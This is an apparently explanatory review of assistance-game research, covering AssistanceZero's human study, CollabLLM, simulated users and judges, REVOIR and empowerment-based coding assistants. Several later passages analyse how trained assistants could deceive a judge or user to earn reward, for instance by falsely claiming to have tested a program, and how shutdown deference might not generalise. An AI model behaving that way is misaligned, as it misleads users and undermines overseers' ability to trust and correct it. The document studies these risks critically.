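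*Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw et al., 2024), an earlier version of this work, claimed success only with simulated humans. For the 2025 paper, Laidlaw et al. recruited sixteen people and gave each a different house from the test set.

Each participant first built the house alone for practice, then built it four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who couldn't see the blueprint. This within-subjects design compares participants with themselves, so differences in skill between them matter less. Participants also get better at building their house as they repeat it, so Laidlaw and colleagues varied the order of the four conditions to avoid favouring any one of them. Participants didn't know which assistant they were playing with, or whether the assistants differed. Laidlaw and colleagues note on the project's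 web page that the house was as new to the human expert as to the AI assistants.

Participants rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned by imitation | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

AssistanceZero closed about 60% of the gap between the fine-tuned assistant and the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues call it "nearly as helpful" as the expert in one place and acknowledge a sizeable gap in another. The second description fits the ratings better, since AssistanceZero's 3.1 is barely above the middle of the scale.

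Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone (p < 0.05). The test was one-sided, meaning it checked only for a reduction, which makes significance easier to reach than in a test for a change in either direction. With only sixteen people, the study provides decent evidence that the assistant reduced their work but doesn't give a very precise estimate of how much.

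Several participants were impressed that when they corrected the assistant by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it would often break the rest. Nobody programmed this behaviour. In training, the simulated human broke blocks that didn't belong in the house, so the network could learn what a broken block implies about the blocks around it. The participants said the fine-tuned assistant didn't help at all.

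The most important result may be that the assistant worked with real people. It had practised only with a simulation based on 18 games by five players, and it then helped strangers build houses it had never seen. The human model was good enough for this to work, though critics had good reason to expect failure, because an assistant can easily learn to exploit the quirks of a simulated partner. This is clear progress from 2018, when Malik and colleagues had only a pilot study.

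### What the experiments leave untested

Laidlaw and colleagues didn't design the study to test safety. Neither player in the game has an off switch, so the assistant never has to choose between obeying an order to stop and continuing to build. It also has little opportunity to deceive anyone, because both players can see the blocks. An experiment on deception would need an environment where the assistant could hide something. The results of Emmons and colleagues suggest that even a well-trained assistant might sometimes have reasons to hide things there.

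The designers also chose the space of goals. Every house a participant might have to build is an arrangement of blocks in the grid, so the assistant can always represent the true goal. The participants didn't choose their houses either, so their goals didn't change during building. An assistant that has learned to infer an assigned blueprint hasn't necessarily learned to infer what someone wants. Isa and colleagues' experiments with the shrinking circle had a similar limitation.

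Researchers could fairly easily test misspecification in the same environment by training an assistant only on houses with flat roofs, then asking people to build houses with pitched roofs. They could count the wrong blocks the assistant places and how many times the person has to break one before the assistant stops replacing it. This would measure how much a wrong prior hurts the assistant's performance, at least for houses. It would also be a mild test of corrigibility, because a strong wrong prior made the passive robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* impossible to correct. AssistanceZero's response to corrections is encouraging, but it was tested on houses similar to those it trained on.

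Training also requires the true goals, both to train the goal head and to compute the reward, and few tasks outside the game come with an exact specification of the goal. The eight human models and the participants gave some idea of how well assistants work with unfamiliar partners, but the assistant in the human study had trained with only one fixed human model. Its performance might have been different with someone who built in an unusual way or deliberately tried to teach it.

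### Replications and follow-ups

No independent group seems to have repeated the house experiments, although Laidlaw and colleagues have published their code and models. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, which appeared about a year later, still calls optimal play in assistance games intractable in general. This is consistent with the house results, since Laidlaw and colleagues don't claim that AssistanceZero plays optimally. But Lazarski and Fisac looked for special cases they could solve exactly, which suggests that AssistanceZero hasn't ended the search for other methods.

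The need for true goals has received some attention. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model that also processes images to infer what someone is trying to do, without ever telling it the right answer. The model watches a person's actions, proposes several possible goals m, and gives each a probability q. Its training reward is

Σ q(m) log[ P(actions | m) P(m) ] − Σ q(m) log q(m).

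P(m) is how plausible the goal is to begin with. P(actions | m) is how likely the person's actions would be if she had that goal, as estimated by a planning program or another language model. The first sum favours goals that explain what she did, and the second favours spreading the probability over several of them.

For example, suppose someone picks up a second plate. Two goals seemed equally likely beforehand, and the action has a 60% chance under the first and 20% under the second. A model that is certain of the first goal scores −1.20, and one that gives each goal 50% scores −1.06. The best possible score, −0.92, goes to a model that gives them 75% and 25%, the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. The model therefore learns to be as uncertain as the evidence warrants, without being told the true goal.

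Zhang and colleagues tested the model in a simple grid world and in a simulated household, where a helper might fetch tableware for someone setting the table. The model was more accurate than slower methods that work through the inference explicitly, and it also helped real people in real time. This suggests an assistant could learn to infer goals in settings where no dataset of goals exists.

This way of learning goals still needs a human model to estimate how likely an action is under each goal. If that estimate is wrong, the best-scoring beliefs will be wrong too. The formula for the helper's behaviour is also simpler than AssistanceZero's search. It takes the actions that would suit each possible goal if that goal were known, and mixes them according to each goal's probability. Such a helper can't work out that waiting is worth 0.16 and guessing −0.2, because waiting has no benefit when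 the goal is known. Combining this way of learning goals with a search like AssistanceZero's is an obvious next step.

MindZero comes from researchers at Johns Hopkins and Peking University, who describe their subject as theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and want. Like the Washington group's work, it is better evidence of interest in the problem than in assistance games themselves. In the retrospective on the bandit paper, its author judged that formalisms of this kind "never really saw much traction" and were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. AssistanceZero is a partial counterexample for complicated settings, but for large models Laidlaw and colleagues have so far offered only a plan, which treats chat messages as the players' actions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a later work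 on language-model assistants, cites their paper and studies the simulated users that such a plan would need.

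## Whether the approach carries over to language models

At the end of the AssistanceZero paper, Laidlaw and colleagues sketch, but do not test, a way to train language models in assistance games. Each chat message is an action, and the state is the conversation so far. The reward parameters θ are a written description of something a person might want done, taken from a large collection. A language model, perhaps with extra training on real chats, reads the description and plays the person. The assistant sees only the messages. When the simulated person ends the conversation, another language model reads the description and judges whether the assistant has completed the task.

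For a coding assistant, θ could instead be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. Developers could hide some of these tests from the person too. Laidlaw and colleagues expect an assistant trained this way to ask more questions and look for bugs.

### One coding conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how training for long conversations can give a model an incentive to ask questions. In one example, a simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, but doesn't say whether to convert capitals to lower case or drop very common words such as "the". An ordinary model immediately writes a function that does both. The user corrects it later, but the final program still fails the tests. The model that Wu and colleagues trained for long conversations first asks about the user's preferences, and its program passes every test.

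Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the user wants to keep the capitals and, independently, a 60% chance that she wants to keep the common words (these numbers are invented). Its best guess is right on both points 42% of the time. If a correct program scores 1 and making her answer a question subtracts 0.05, a guess that ends the conversation scores 0.42 on average and asking first scores 0.95. If only the first reply counted, asking would score 0, because a question passes no tests.

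Wu and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the two first replies. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the reply with the code in it. A score based only on the tests gave both replies zero, since one contained a wrong program and the other contained no program. When a simulator continued the conversation for two or three more turns, the reply that asked a question scored much higher.

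The incentive to look for bugs arises later in the conversation. Suppose the user tries the function on one file and is about to leave satisfied, but the model notices that it crashes on an empty file. If the user's rating sets the reward, mentioning the crash gains nothing and may lower the rating. If a hidden test uses an empty file, the model loses reward unless it repairs the function. This mainly encourages the model to repair bugs. It needs to report one only if the user has to decide something, such as whether an empty file should produce an empty list or an error message. The model also has no reason to look for bugs that none of the tests would catch.

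### Experiments with hidden goals

CollabLLM, from researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, came out two months before the 2025 AssistanceZero paper. They present it as a fix for single-turn training, but it has most of the recipe. A language model plays a user with a goal that the assistant can't see. Training scores each reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation. The reward combines task success, a length penalty and a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

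Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model. The table shows the results for one of their training methods, which teaches the model to prefer the better of two replies:

| Task | Original model | Original model told to ask questions | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to the goal, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code (passes the tests) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
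| Mathematics (correct answer) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

They also had 201 people write a document with one of the three assistants. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Some people complained that it asked for information they had already given.

Later work has used similar set-ups with different rewards. *SpeakRL* (2025) trains a model on 25,000 synthetic conversations, with a judge model rewarding good clarifying questions. It reports a success rate 80% higher than the original model's and about 5% higher than Claude Sonnet 4's. *Asking What Matters* (2026) removes information from real software issues and trains a model to ask for what is missing, again rewarding the quality of its questions. Both differ from an assistance game, where asking a question is not rewarded in itself. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*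 (2026) is closer to the coding version of the recipe. Its simulated user has the full specification of a program and answers only what the model asks. On each turn, the model must either ask a question or submit its code.

Much more capable models also have trouble with hidden goals. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested leading models on long coding tasks. The best solved about 50% when they received all the instructions at the start, but only 25–27% when a simulated user revealed the requirements one at a time. This shows that the problem assistance games describe has persisted as models have improved, but not that assistance games would close the gap.

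### When the simulated user or the judge is wrong

The approach requires a simulated user that behaves like a real one. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Joseph Suh and colleagues at Berkeley measured how training with an unrealistic simulator affects an assistant. They trained copies of one small model with the same judges and scoring rules, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a person. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people did writing tasks, each with two assistants side by side, and chose the better reply at every turn.

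| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the simulator trained on real messages | Wins against the original model, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the other simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Practice with the role-player raised the assistant's score by twenty points but made no measurable difference to real people. Role-playing models tend to be more cooperative and better organised than people. Giving the role-player a personality trait, such as impatience, improved the assistant somewhat in automated tests, but using a more capable language model as the role-player brought no significant gain. Larger simulators did help if they were trained on real messages. This agrees with the Minecraft results on human models.

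CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and people still preferred the resulting assistant. The two studies differ in their models and rewards, so it's hard to say why one assistant improved and the other didn't.

Making the simulated user more difficult isn't enough either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) kept the task, the reward and the training method fixed and varied how much of the user's reply reached the assistant. Assistants trained with less informative users served such users no better than assistants trained with forthcoming ones. One likely reason is that the assistant needed the missing information to earn the reward, so it had little to learn from.

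A bad judge does more damage to the argument about deception. In the recipe, the reward depends on a judge's opinion of whether the assistant has satisfied θ, so the assistant can get a high reward by fooling the judge. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that there would be less incentive to deceive, which seems right, since a judge who knows the goal is harder to fool than a user who can't check the work. But if the assistant falsely says it has tested the program, a judge who can read only the conversation may believe it, just as the user does. Hidden tests would catch the lie if the program fails them, but most of what people ask for doesn't come with tests.

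Developers may also want to do without a separate judge. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that assistants did better when the reward came from the simulated user, and that training took much less computation. The experiment didn't test for deception, but an assistant can once again gain by misleading the user if the simulated user supplies the reward.

### What training selects

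Better judges and simulators would not answer Rohin Shah's main objection. He describes deep learning as a search for a program that performs well in training, and it is this program, rather than the search itself, that is intelligent. For assistance games to make such a system safe, the program would have to reason like an assistant, staying uncertain about what people want and observing them to learn more. But engineers don't write the program, so they can't build this reasoning into it. They can only constrain its behaviour on the training inputs. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them reason as CIRL describes. Shah adds that anyone who tries to solve this problem ends up rediscovering many of the directions that other alignment researchers already work on.

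Suppose that in training, short requests usually leave something out and long ones don't. One program might keep track of what the user could want and ask when the answer would change its code. Another might ask two questions whenever a request is short. A third might aim for the judge's approval and ask questions only because they lead to it. All three could earn the same reward. But given a long request with one crucial omission, the program that relies on length would write the wrong code without asking. The program that aims for approval would stop serving the user if it found an easier way to get that approval.

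Training a system in an assistance game does not necessarily produce one that reasons like an assistant. The theorems about deference describe the best policy for a game, but training produces a network that did well in the games it was trained on.

The experiments show some signs of this difference. After its first stage of training, the model in *Asking What Matters* often asked about details already in the request, and asked generic questions that didn't fit the case. Further training was meant to correct both habits. Wu and colleagues tested their coding assistant on another task, a mix of ambiguous and clear questions. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. Training had made it somewhat better at telling the two apart, but also more likely to ask questions in general.

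One reply to Shah is that behaviour is what matters. A person who gets the right program has no reason to care whether the model represented its uncertainty or followed a good habit, and developers can test the habit with real users. This is convincing for ordinary help, where a failure wastes some time and developers can retrain the model. It's less convincing for shutdown, because the argument that a machine will defer depends on its reasons for deferring. A model that accepted shutdown out of habit in training might not accept it in a situation that training never included.

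Shah's objection also applies to RLHF and every other way of training a network, so it is no reason to prefer those methods to assistance games. A defender can accept the objection and still hold that training on an assistance game is better.

### Keeping the reasoning outside the network

Another reply is Russell's, which is to build systems in which engineers write the reasoning themselves. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, show what this could look like with current language models. They define a conversational assistance game, in which the hidden θ is a description of the user's intent in ordinary language. Their system, called REVOIR, needs no training. At each turn it does the following:

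1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. These ratings become the system's beliefs.
2. The system simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates its beliefs and estimates how good its next action would then be.
3. It asks the question if this estimate, minus the cost of asking, is higher than the value of acting now.

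Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The right response is worth 1, and a question costs the user 0.1 (the numbers are invented). If the response ends the conversation, acting now is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 0.9, so the system asks. If the user can correct a wrong response, also at a cost of 0.1, acting now is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96,

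and the system acts. When mistakes are cheap to fix, a user may prefer an assistant that makes a few to one that always asks. When a mistake can't be undone, the first calculation applies.

In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a system that always asked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a model of the user that differed from the simulator used in the tests, so it didn't have perfect knowledge of the user. But the user model and the simulator were both language models, and no humans took part. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they had more time to reason, so more reasoning doesn't by itself produce the behaviour that assistance games recommend.

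This partly answers Shah. Engineers know why REVOIR asks a question, because they wrote the rule, and they can read its list of possible intents. But the list, the ratings and the estimates of value all come from a trained network. If the network leaves the user's actual intent off the list, the calculation can't account for it. REVOIR also plans only one question ahead, because planning a whole conversation exactly is intractable.

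Developers may also be tempted to save computation by removing the explicit reasoning, since AssistanceZero did just as well when it stopped searching after training. The network that remained would again be a program that nobody had designed.

### Helping people without guessing their goals

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that tries to increase the user's empowerment without inferring her goals. Empowerment is roughly how much her choices affect what happens next. When she is typing something predictable, her next keystroke has little effect, so the assistant writes the predictable part and stops where she has a real choice to make.

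To train it, Ellis and colleagues take programs from a dataset, cut each one at a random point, and ask a language model how likely the text after the cut is. They keep the longest continuation with

−log₂ p(continuation | text so far) < η,

and train the assistant to produce it. With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability of at least about 80%. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 98%, 95%, 97% and 40%. The first three together have a probability of about 90%, and adding the fourth lowers this to 36%, so the assistant learns to stop after the third. The method needs no ratings, no simulated user and no reward.

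In one study, eighteen people each worked on a Python problem with this assistant and with an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Fourteen said they would rather use the empowering assistant (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, against 6.18% for the other model, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333. Eleven participants found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance. For this study, Ellis and colleagues used η = 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 1/16, so the assistant completed more than just the obvious text.

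The study shows that people like an assistant that stops at the right point. It didn't compare this assistant with one that infers their goals, so it doesn't show which they would prefer. If a programmer is about to make a common mistake, the method may also lead the assistant to complete it for her, because the mistake is predictable. Ellis and colleagues trained on attempted solutions without checking whether they worked. An assistant rewarded when the code passes hidden tests would have an incentive to fix the mistake.

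Ellis and colleagues regard empowerment as a special case of assistance games, in which the person's influence is used as a proxy for what they want. Shallow Review lists their paper and AssistanceZero under the same research agenda. This proxy is attractive for safety because an assistant that leaves decisions to people can do less harm by misjudging their values. But it also can't help with many tasks that depend on what they want.

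### What language models already know about people

When Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019, it was unclear how a machine could learn human values at all. Developers have since trained language models on much of what people have written about what they want. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that training on human text produces a model that understands human values "fairly innately". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that models inherit many humanlike motivations from this training.

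Language models help with one of the hardest parts of an assistance game, specifying the list of possible goals Θ, because they encode everyday facts, such as what rubber bands are and that people need air. REVOIR uses a language model to propose what a user might mean, so nobody has to write down Θ beforehand. A goal written in ordinary language also doesn't have to be a utility function. It can include the fact that the mayor hasn't decided between a library and a clinic, though the judge still has to turn that description into a score. Spizzirri would object that the system still optimises against a fixed model of human preferences, even if the model includes uncertainty.

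A prior needs a list of possibilities and a probability for each, and the probabilities are harder to get. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that a language model's own probabilities often change with irrelevant details such as typos and the length of the text. They instead ask the model to rate each possibility in words, which works well enough to choose questions but may not give accurate probabilities. The off-switch results depend on the machine's uncertainty matching its evidence. Also, nobody has written about the unimagined outcomes that worried Yudkowsky.

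A model that knows about people in general still needs the rest of the framework. It can understand human values very well and still not know which of two programs a particular user wants. The models in *SWE-INTERACT* were trained on an enormous amount of human text, but their success rate still fell by about half when the requirements arrived gradually. A model may also understand what people value without acting on it, and could use that understanding to please a judge. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman.

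Language models have made it much easier to learn what people generally value. This weakens the case for inferring all of those values from behaviour, which was a large part of the original programme. But the assistance game is still a reasonable account of how to find out what a particular person wants while helping her.

### Whether developers use it

No leading AI developer appears to have reported training a model in an assistance game. This is only weak evidence that none has, because companies publish little about their training methods and may train with simulated users and hidden goals without calling it an assistance game. Microsoft researchers co-wrote CollabLLM, but it was a research project that used a small open model.

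One company, Gensyn, describes its research prototype in *Introducing CodeAssist* as an early demonstration of assistance games for coding, but gives no measurements of how well it works. The prototype helps people with programming exercises and runs on their own computers. A fixed language model writes the suggestions, and a second model learns when and how to help from the lines that the user keeps, corrects or deletes. The announcement doesn't describe any estimate of the user's goal. A user who keeps a faulty line because it looks right may also teach the assistant to offer more like it.
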